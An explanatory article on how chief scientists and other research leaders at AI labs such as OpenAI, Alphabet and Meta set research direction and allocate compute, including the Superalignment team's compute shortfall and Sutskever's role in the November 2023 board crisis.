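# The role of chief scientists in setting research direction at AI labs

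## What a chief scientist does and how a lab chooses its research

A chief scientist holds the senior research post at a company. In companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), the chief scientist decides, or advises those who decide, which problems researchers work on, by which methods and in what order. These choices make up the company's research direction and affect how quickly its models gain new abilities and how much effort goes into safety work, including alignment, the attempt to get a model to pursue what people intend and value.

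A chief scientist's powers differ widely between companies. At OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, the chief scientist shares decisions about computing power with another executive. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the chief scientist advises while someone else runs the AI laboratory. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version of the post chief science officer. AI companies also employ chief research officers, chief technology officers and chief AI officers, any of whom may have more say over research than the chief scientist.

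Before there was an AI industry, large American companies gave the title of chief scientist to a senior researcher close to top management. Jack Goldman, chief scientist of the copier company Xerox, persuaded it to open the Palo Alto Research Center in 1970. Researchers there built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical display, but Xerox made little money from it and other companies profited from the ideas. At IBM, Lewis Branscomb advised as chief scientist from 1972 to 1986, while Ralph Gomory ran the laboratories as director of research. AI companies have the same split between advising on research and running it, and the same difficulty turning a laboratory's work into something the parent company can sell.

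### What a lab spends its computing power on

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, is the scarcest resource at a frontier lab, a company whose models are at or near the highest general capability of the day. Researchers start work on a new model by training small models to see whether a change in the data or the training method helps. They repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, since a method that works on a small model may fail on a big one. They also use existing models to generate synthetic training data, and they train some models that are never released. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. The company then needs compute to run that model every time a user asks it something, which is called inference.

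Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided the research part of this spending. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 9.6% of it. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers, which spent $141 million and $216 million over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The margins of error are wide because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each run from the computation it probably needed, the efficiency of the chips and a rental price between $1.50 and $3 an hour. MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if its Hailuo video models are left out of the training total. These are shares of dollars spent, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller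 share of the computation than of the spending.

Even with those reservations, all three companies used most of their research compute on work other than the runs that produced released models. A company at the frontier has many plausible directions and must use compute to find out which ones work. A company further back can copy what succeeded elsewhere and skip part of that search. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, but Z.ai's does not. Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three cases.

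A lab's users compete with its researchers for chips. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's resources, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Research had the larger share in 2024, and press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's inference spending that year at $1.8 billion. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or roughly 17 times its capacity two years before. One million H100s could handle dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, at the same time. But OpenAI now also serves around a billion people, which leaves less chip time for experiments.

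Labs inside larger companies also have to compete for computing power. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI labs of Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, share their parent companies' machines with cloud customers and other AI applications. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so they can see the trade-off in what they pay for it.

Training and inference are also partial substitutes, since a developer can improve answers either by training a model for longer or by letting the finished model do more calculation per answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* concluded that a lab that can freely trade one for the other should devote comparable amounts of computation to each. The calculation starts from a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words)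 a day, or some 36 trillion a year. Models of that period trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. One training run therefore took about as much computation as generating 30 trillion tokens, close to a year of serving users. The comparison excludes experiments, which require additional computation.

Staff time is also limited. OpenAI's research organisation has about 500 people and some 300 projects to rank, according to Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025). Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told GeekWire (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) that to concentrate on building models, the team has put off much of a long list of things it believes it should be doing.

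### Why research and product goals conflict

A reporter for MIT Technology Review, in an interview with OpenAI's research heads that OODA Loop excerpted, wrote of an "inherent tension between research and product". This tension can arise even among honest people who agree on the odds and the payoffs, because they may value distant gains differently. Suppose a lab can use a block of machines either to serve customers, for a guaranteed gain of 1 unit this quarter, or to test a new training method that has a one in ten chance of yielding 15 units in two years. The expected gain from the test is 0.1 × 15, or 1.5 units. A research leader who values a distant gain as highly as a near one will choose the test. An executive who halves the value of anything two years away, because a rival may arrive first or the money may run out, will value the test at 0.75 units and choose to serve customers.

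Real cases are harder because nobody knows the odds. The benefit of serving users shows up in revenue within weeks, while the only evidence for exploratory research, meaning work on methods that may never prove useful, is its advocates' estimates. The revenue also funds next year's research, so a lab that gives its products too little compute may end up with less compute for everything.

Spending on the present scale adds to the pressure on research leaders. Meta expects capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts how Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, aside several times at the end of 2025 to tell him that "this model has to work". Her message was reasonable, but it gives a research leader good reason to favour methods that competitors have already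 shown to work.

Deadlines can change the science too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in 2025, than its predecessor GPT-4.5. More training was possible but would have taken longer, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably decided against it because of market pressure. This is an outsider's inference about motive, but it is plausible partly because a general shortage of money does not explain the choice. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

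Product work also contributes to research. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman argued that hundreds of millions of people using the company's products helps improve its research, and he assigned Mark Chen, the chief research officer, to integrate research tightly with product development. This arrangement speeds up work with a visible use but does less for projects that no product team is waiting for, which depend on someone with the power to protect them.

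### Four powers over research

That protection can come from four powers, which one person rarely holds together: writing the roadmap, allocating compute, hiring and organising people, and deciding what the company releases or publishes.

A lab's roadmap sets out which problems and methods to pursue, and in what order. Whoever writes it can commit the whole lab to a single approach. When OpenAI announced the appointment of Jakub Pachocki, its current chief scientist, it credited him with helping to turn the company towards scaling, the strategy of training ever larger systems on more data and compute (OpenAI, 2024). He was therefore influencing OpenAI's research direction before he became chief scientist.

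Compute allocation, the decision about how much computing power each project or team receives, determines which planned projects go ahead this month and which wait. It is also the power that other executives have most reason to contest, because the sales side needs the same chips.

Hiring and organising people, which includes recruiting, choosing team leaders, and creating or closing groups, works more slowly. Witman describes a memo that Wang sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in April 2025, before Wang joined the company. In it, Wang advised him to rely on a small number of very able people and to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with Llama 4, Meta's model of that spring, and was ready to rebuild the team. Rebuilding a team alters research direction for years, because new researchers bring their own methods and the people who would have defended the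 old ones may have left.

The power over release and publication is the power to decide whether a model reaches the public, whether outsiders can download it, and whether researchers may publish their methods. Some labs have a safety framework, a set of published rules that tie development or release to tests for dangerous capabilities. At those labs, this power includes holding a model back. A head of research may have only part of this power, or none. Farhadi told GeekWire that he remains "a big advocate of open source", and he led an expansion of open-source work at his previous employer, the Allen Institute for AI. But Microsoft has not opened its frontier models, and GeekWire saw no sign that it would soon.

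### The chief scientist and the posts around it

Line authority is the power to direct staff and budgets, rather than advise those who do. Google's reorganisation of August 2026 illustrates the difference. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis announced it in the messages to staff that make up *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis becomes chief scientist of Alphabet and will advise on models and research. Koray Kavukcuoglu takes charge of Google DeepMind, oversees the Gemini models and frontier research, and reports to Pichai. Hassabis can try to persuade Kavukcuoglu to run or drop an experiment, but Kavukcuoglu has the authority to decide.

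A chief research officer manages research staff and sees that the work gets done. OpenAI has both a chief research officer and a chief scientist, and the boundary between the two jobs is loose. Chen's brief includes pushing the frontier "in capability and safety", which could equally describe a chief scientist's job. A chief technology officer usually looks after engineering and the systems that research runs on, though some work closer to the science, as Kavukcuoglu did when he held the title at Google DeepMind.

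The chief AI officer is an executive who runs all of a company's AI work, including its products. At Meta, the chief AI officer ranks above the chief scientist. Wang, who holds the post there, founded the data company Scale AI, and Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes his appointment as a bet on a start-up founder over a veteran researcher. The chief executive appoints all these people, sets the overall budget and can overrule any of them, within any limits the board sets.

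The table lists the holders for December 2026. A blank cell means that the answer is unknown.

| Company | Holder and title | In post since | Reports to | Documented powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | May 2024 | | Roadmap and compute allocation, both shared with Mark Chen |
| Anthropic | Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | | | Release, jointly with the chief executive, under the 2024 safety framework |
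| Alphabet | Demis Hassabis, chief scientist | August 2026 | | None over Google DeepMind, which he advises |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs | July 2025 | Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer | Roadmap |
| Microsoft AI | Karén Simonyan, chief scientist | March 2024 | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI | |
| Tencent | Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist | December 2025 | Martin Lau, president | Organising people, as head of the language-model and AI infrastructure departments |

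Some of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the office-holders themselves. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (Pachocki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the two men prioritise compute and why they are betting on an automated researcher, an AI system that could produce new ideas by itself. At Alphabet level, Hassabis had no clear predecessor, as Jeff Dean had been chief scientist of Google. IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026) reported Dean's departure on 5 August.

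Meta had two chief scientists at once in 2025, Zhao at its new superintelligence lab and Yann LeCun, who kept the title at its older research group, FAIR. According to *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025), both would report to Wang. Zuckerberg said that Zhao would set the new lab's research agenda, and the roadmap entry is based on that statement. Meta has since made Dawn Song vice president of AI research, an appointment that *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026) covered in June 2026. It is unclear how Song and Zhao divide the work.

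The entries for Zhao, Simonyan and Yao rest on announcements and reports from 2025 or earlier, so they are less certain than the others, and Simonyan's is the least certain. Microsoft named him chief scientist when it set up Microsoft AI, its consumer AI division, in March 2024. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a team to build Microsoft's own frontier models. Fortune (2025) named Simonyan as the team's chief scientist, while Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described Suleyman as its leader. By August 2026 GeekWire was describing Farhadi, a corporate vice president, as the team's head and did not mention Simonyan. Microsoft as a whole has a separate chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Udinmwen's *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (2026) covers his warning that people are falling behind in understanding AI.

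## Ilya Sutskever at OpenAI, a chief scientist with a board seat

Ilya Sutskever joined OpenAI from Google at its founding in late 2015 and was its chief scientist when he left in May 2024. He was one of three researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the modern boom in neural networks. He also sat on OpenAI's board of directors, so he worked under the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could vote to dismiss him.

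The founders had meant a scientist to have a vote on the board. In November 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk, an early backer, with a plan for a board of Musk, Altman and Sutskever, who would later elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, so the company's senior scientist would have shared power over its release. OpenAI (2024) published the email while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk.

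### The turn towards compute

In early 2016, Sutskever told Musk in an email that a lack of key ideas was holding AI back, that very able people produce such ideas, and that massive clusters of machines "play a less important role".

Sixteen months later his emphasis had changed. In a June 2017 update to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, he explained, a large cluster had let a lab run many experiments at once but not run one very large experiment any faster, so a university group could still compete with Google. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment, which let them run one 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a serious competitor needed had grown 10 to 100 times. He asked for ten times as many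 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, within one or two months.

Sutskever explained the request in an email of July 2017. He wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers struggle to keep an experiment's details in their heads and improve on it if training takes longer, and they use a bigger model if it takes less time. Training time therefore stays about the same, and the speed of the hardware determines the largest model that anyone will try. Sutskever also listed several ideas that were needed, besides larger models, to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system as capable as a person. One was how a system could apply what it learned on one task to another. He bet that researchers would find these ideas once they could run the right experiments in ten days.

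Sutskever wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. The equipment would cost up to $12 million, and running it would cost $5 million to $6 million over the next year. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories at the time, had about 100,000 GPUs.

The experiments he had in mind were mostly about games and robots. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, teaching a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, and studying agents that improve by competing with one another. In August 2017 the Dota program beat a leading human player in a one-against-one match. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Sutskever testified that this victory led to the realisation that OpenAI would "need a big computer" (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). He had been asking for a bigger cluster two months before the match, so the win probably strengthened his existing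 case. A March 2024 post by OpenAI (2024), which Sutskever signed with Altman, Brockman and two other co-founders, also dates the realisation to early 2017.

OpenAI selected and published the emails to answer Musk. They are still good evidence of what Sutskever believed, because he wrote them years before the lawsuit. They do not show that he devised the strategy alone, and Jakub Pachocki, his eventual successor, also contributed to it.

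Sutskever was right about the direction but badly wrong about some of the timing and cost. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years. He also thought that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough for AGI, but OpenAI expected to spend roughly $10 billion on research compute in 2025.

Even that estimate was far beyond the means of a charity. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to the March 2024 post. Its founders had concluded they would need billions a year. They discussed creating a for-profit company, but Musk wanted a majority of the shares and control, and he left in February 2018 after the others refused. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's board. Microsoft then invested $13 billion in three rounds and supplied custom-built supercomputers.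 It also obtained an exclusive licence to commercialise OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI kept the right to sell it too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described these terms at the trial.

Sutskever's research strategy had therefore made the company dependent on an outside investor. The 2017 negotiations also strained his relations with Altman. In an email that September, he and Brockman wrote that they had not been able to "fully trust" Altman's judgements and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* covered the exchange when the lawsuit made it public.

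### The Superalignment team and its promised compute

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success upset Sutskever's plans by setting off a rush of funding that he could not control and that strengthened Altman's position, according to Fortune (2025), which drew on excerpts from a book. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products during her years there, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

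In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime alignment researcher at the company. The team's job was to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. That month, on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the goal was to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027.

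People can correct a model if they can tell its answer is bad, but they may be unable to judge the work of a system far more capable than themselves. In research published in December 2023, the team studied a small version of this problem by having a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one, with the weaker model standing in for humans.

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who described three possible readings of this promise and said that OpenAI never told the team which one it meant. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team might receive 20 units in each of the four years, for a total of 80. It might instead receive 20 units in total, either as 5 a year or as 1 or 2 in each of the first three years and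 the remaining 14 to 17 in the last.

The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity, which grew 17-fold by the end of 2025. If the compute secured by July 2023 was close to OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year, 20% of it would equal 1.2% of the capacity two years later. The true share could be higher, since "secured" may have included machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

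Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter. Researchers could ask for additional "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One of the six said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

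All six spoke anonymously, and some feared losing their jobs or shares. Departing employees had to sign agreements that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares if they criticised it. Altman later said that he had not known of the provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Leike supported part of the account under his own name, writing after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

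OpenAI could have argued that a small first-year share was consistent with a four-year promise. That defence became much weaker in May 2024, when the company closed the team with more than three years of the promise left. The evidence that the team got far less than it expected is therefore fairly strong, though nobody has published the actual allocation. Sutskever's authority was also limited, since other executives could turn down the team's requests for chips even though he was chief scientist, a director and the team's co-leader.

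### The memo to the independent directors

By autumn 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever described what he did next in a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, on the forum LessWrong, contains extracts from it.

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because removal was not feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left the board. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. But in the deposition, the year is how long he had considered removal. He assembled the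 evidence after he talked to the independent directors and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

The resulting memo was 52 pages long and opened with the charge that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to dismiss him. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he believed Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. He also sent the board a memo criticizing Brockman.

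Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Lawyers for OpenAI asked Sutskever whether he had checked several of the memo's claims with the people involved. One claim was that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken to Brockman about a claim concerning Brockman's earlier career. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He testified that he had since learned the critical importance of first-hand knowledge.

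One of the memo's claims was that Altman had lied to Murati about whether the general counsel thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the internal board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati has since testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth. This appears to be the same episode, so the claim now has a first-hand witness, but she is the person Sutskever had relied on from the start.

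McCauley testified that the directors were worried about Altman's resistance to oversight and about lies, and that senior leaders were bringing them concerns of their own. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Altman replied under oath that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The lawsuit was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, and the verdict did not settle whether the memo was accurate.

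Sutskever had financial reasons to protect OpenAI and Altman, its chief executive. His stake in the company was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His continued criticism of Altman is more credible because it went against those interests.

Press accounts at the time emphasised a different motive. Fortune (2023) described a disagreement between Sutskever and Altman over how quickly to commercialise AI products and how to limit their potential harm. That disagreement is less prominent in the sworn evidence. The memo did accuse Altman of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI, but it attributed the danger to dishonesty and bad management. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", safe AGI included.

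### Pachocki's promotion and the control of research

In 2023 OpenAI promoted Pachocki to a rank close to Sutskever's. Other press reports suggested that Sutskever felt slighted and that the promotion contributed to his break with Altman.

The deposition supports part of this story. In a section of the memo that the lawyers called "the Jakub story", Sutskever accused Altman of lying, of undermining both Murati and Sutskever himself, and of "pitting Jakub against Ilya". When a lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The section was substantial. It began around page 21 of the memo, and the next section the lawyers raised began about sixteen pages later.

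Sutskever did not mention a promotion in that answer, and it came too late to have started the quarrel, though it may well have made it worse. He had been thinking about Altman's removal since at least November 2022, and he had put his mistrust in writing five years before that.

The memo also described another dispute over who controlled research. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought Altman should have rejected these conditions outright, and faulted him for neither accepting nor rejecting them. By Sutskever's account, Altman had twice left senior researchers unsure who was in charge. Such uncertainty particularly harms a chief scientist, because a researcher who doubts the chief scientist's authority can take a disagreement to the chief executive. But this is only Sutskever's side of both disputes.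 The sworn evidence does not include Pachocki's version, and Altman may have believed he was keeping the peace between people he needed.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Sutskever gave him the news. The board also removed Brockman as a director and made Murati interim chief executive. Its public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

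On the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other three, who had just voted with him, were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

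At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives said that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

Meanwhile, staff were turning against the directors. McCauley testified that she and others heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds of employees said they would accept. Sutskever had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way". He told the court that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan.

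By Monday he had changed sides. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he had publicly written that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and had threatened to resign unless the board did. Five days after the dismissal, the directors, including Sutskever, voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever said at the trial that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the reversal "a Hail Mary". He, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats.

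### Why the vote did not hold

Sutskever's board seat gave him a vote on who ran the company, which few chief scientists have. The three independent directors made up only half of the six-person board, so they needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, and Sutskever's was the only one they were likely to get. Because he worked at the company, he could also give them evidence that part-time directors would have struggled to get themselves.

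A director's power over research direction is indirect, however. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the managers and chooses the chief executive but does not run the organisation. Sutskever could vote to replace the chief executive, but his vote did not entitle him to give Superalignment more GPUs in the next quarterly budget. Murati, his main ally against Altman, was one of the executives who had refused to provide them.

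Poor preparation was one weakness. Sutskever thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had rarely spoken to Toner or McCauley during 2023, and at one point he had supported asking Toner to leave the board over her article criticising OpenAI. The directors' case relied heavily on Murati's screenshots, and nobody had checked it with the other executives it named. A slower inquiry might have given the directors evidence they could show employees and Microsoft.

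A board can normally dismiss a chief executive because the company and its assets stay behind when he leaves. OpenAI's most valuable asset was its researchers, who could leave too. Sutskever had argued in 2017 that OpenAI could not succeed without enormous amounts of hardware, which Microsoft eventually provided. After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft could offer the researchers jobs and supercomputers, and it already held a licence to OpenAI's technology. Investors led by Microsoft pressed for Altman's return and for changes to the board, according to Fortune (2023).

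The directors could have held out only if they were willing to see OpenAI fall apart. Toner had said that this might be acceptable, and Sutskever disagreed. Because he put the company's survival first, the employees' threat was bound to sway him. Better evidence might have led fewer people to join the revolt, which is the best argument that the removal could have succeeded. But as long as most of the staff preferred Altman and had another employer waiting, the board could do little with its legal authority.

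### Safety work after the crisis

Sutskever remained an employee for another six months but never returned to work. According to some reports, he led Superalignment remotely during this time, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it.

Five of those sources said the team had more difficulty getting compute after the board crisis, while the sixth said the problem had existed from the beginning. Both accounts can be true if requests failed before November and failed more often afterwards. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only team member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's share. If so, his standing as a co-founder and scientist had helped the team get compute, and he lost that standing by using his vote as a director.

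OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024 (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In his deposition, he said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and he then founded Safe Superintelligence. Leike, who resigned the same week, was much more critical, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members of the team, which had numbered about 25, that it was closing the team and moving them to other work.

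OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation so that they would no longer work in isolation. Holmes reported this explanation in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* and thought that critics had good reason to be sceptical. An advantage of the arrangement is that alignment researchers who work beside the people training the next model can test their methods on it and may find it easier to get them adopted. The risk is that, without a separate team or budget, work on systems that do not yet exist will lose out to the needs of the next release.

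In their public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and they put more weight on examining models under development than on theoretical work about controlling much more powerful ones. They were therefore partly disagreeing with him about research direction. Superalignment was based on the assumption that superintelligence would need new methods and that researchers had to start looking for them years in advance. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that the team had been doing "the most important work for the long term".

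At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it would also dissolve her team, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. She testified that OpenAI announced the end of Superalignment at the same time, but Kahn had reported that closure in May, days after it happened, and the earlier date is more reliable. OpenAI let her team look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products require large amounts of compute, but she said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever had built OpenAI's early strategy on the view that the mission did require large amounts of compute.

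At least six other safety researchers, from several teams, had already left OpenAI in the months before May 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. Later that year he estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term safety had left. The estimate comes from someone who had resigned in protest, and it depends on whom he counted as long-term safety staff. It also doesn't account for people OpenAI may have hired as replacements or reassigned to similar work. Even a much lower figure would have meant a serious loss of experience in a field where OpenAI had said a year earlier that it had no solution.

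## How OpenAI's research leaders divide computing power

Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, helps decide how many chips teams get, along with Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Sutskever lacked this power in practice and could not get other executives to approve enough chips for a team he led.

Pachocki has worked at OpenAI since 2017. As director of research, he led the development of GPT-4 and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, according to OpenAI. Chen joined in 2018 after several years as a trader. Broadly, Pachocki sets the roadmap, while Chen manages the research organisation and is responsible for getting the work done. But they share much of the job. In Latent Space's podcast interview *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said the two "jointly manage the research efforts". They also steer the choice of evaluations, the tests that show whether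 a model has gained a particular ability. This lets them influence research before they allocate any compute, because a method looks promising only if some test measures what it improves.

The roadmap has three main parts. In pretraining, a model gains general knowledge by learning to predict the text in a huge collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training process rewards good answers, which teaches it to reason. Alignment and post-training then shape how the finished model behaves. Chen thinks the broad roadmap should stay stable so that people can see where their work is heading, while the order of projects and the resources for each can change. In 2025, Pachocki and colleagues described the overall target as an automated researcher.

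### The ranking of 300 projects

Every one to two months, Pachocki and Chen go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, from large frontier model training runs to small experiments. They try to understand each project, rank them all, and then allocate compute accordingly. Chen told Core Memory that a research staff of 500 needs to know the priorities, and that the allocation is one way he and Pachocki communicate them.

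Two executives do not have time to review 300 projects properly. If they spent a 40-hour week on the spreadsheet, each project would get eight minutes, so they must rely on what team leaders tell them and on opinions they already hold. Chen said researchers are "very creative in the ways that they try to make backroom deals" for GPUs. He said the hardest decision is telling a team that OpenAI cannot fund its project for now.

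Pachocki explained how he sets priorities in an April 2026 interview, which The Transcript Desk published as a transcript titled *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. OpenAI first reserves a large block of compute for the methods it expects to scale best and to do most for general intelligence. Pachocki admitted that this is not always the most efficient use of the chips, because they could slightly speed up many smaller projects instead. He accepts this because he thinks a lab that spreads its compute across every project may never finish the most important work. When he compares methods, he asks whether researchers understand why a method works, whether it will keep working at larger sizes, and whether later projects can build on it.

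By June 2026, the two men were giving more direct instructions about compute. Chen told Latent Space that each research organisation now contributes three to five large bets to the main roadmap, and that these get most of the attention and big blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute to use on ideas they believe in. If by organisations Chen meant the three parts of the roadmap, OpenAI has 9 to 15 large bets, far fewer than the 300 projects on the earlier spreadsheet.

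Chen also said that researchers can change the leaders' minds with "cold hard evidence", and that several projects the leaders hadn't asked for have become core parts of the roadmap. But if the leaders mainly want to know whether a method scales, researchers need compute to produce that evidence.

### Why an unfunded idea cannot prove itself

Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute for the next two months. Its leaders reserve 600 for the next frontier model and give the other 400 to research teams in order of rank. Each team needs a minimum amount to test its method on a model large enough to convince the leaders.

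| Rank | Invented project | Units needed for a convincing test | Units received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Longer reasoning | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | Data filter | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | Coding practice | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | Learning after release | 80 | 30 |
| 5 | Video | 90 | 0 |

The learning-after-release team can train a small model with its 30 units and may get good results. The leaders can reasonably reply that many methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and the team could only answer that objection by running the 80-unit test.

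Suppose the data filter does not work and learning after release does, contrary to what the leaders expected. The data filter fails its full test, so the leaders can move it down at the next review. The learning-after-release team returns with the same small result as before, while the teams above it bring two months of new evidence. The leaders discover their mistake about the data filter because they gave it the computing power for a full test, but they can stay wrong about learning after release for years.

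If the lab divided its compute equally, each team would get 80 units, and only the learning-after-release team could complete its test. Pachocki worries about spreading compute too thin in this way. The lab could instead postpone the coding project for one cycle and give the learning-after-release test all the compute it needs. This would delay a project that its leaders think is more likely to succeed so that they could find out whether they are right to doubt another.

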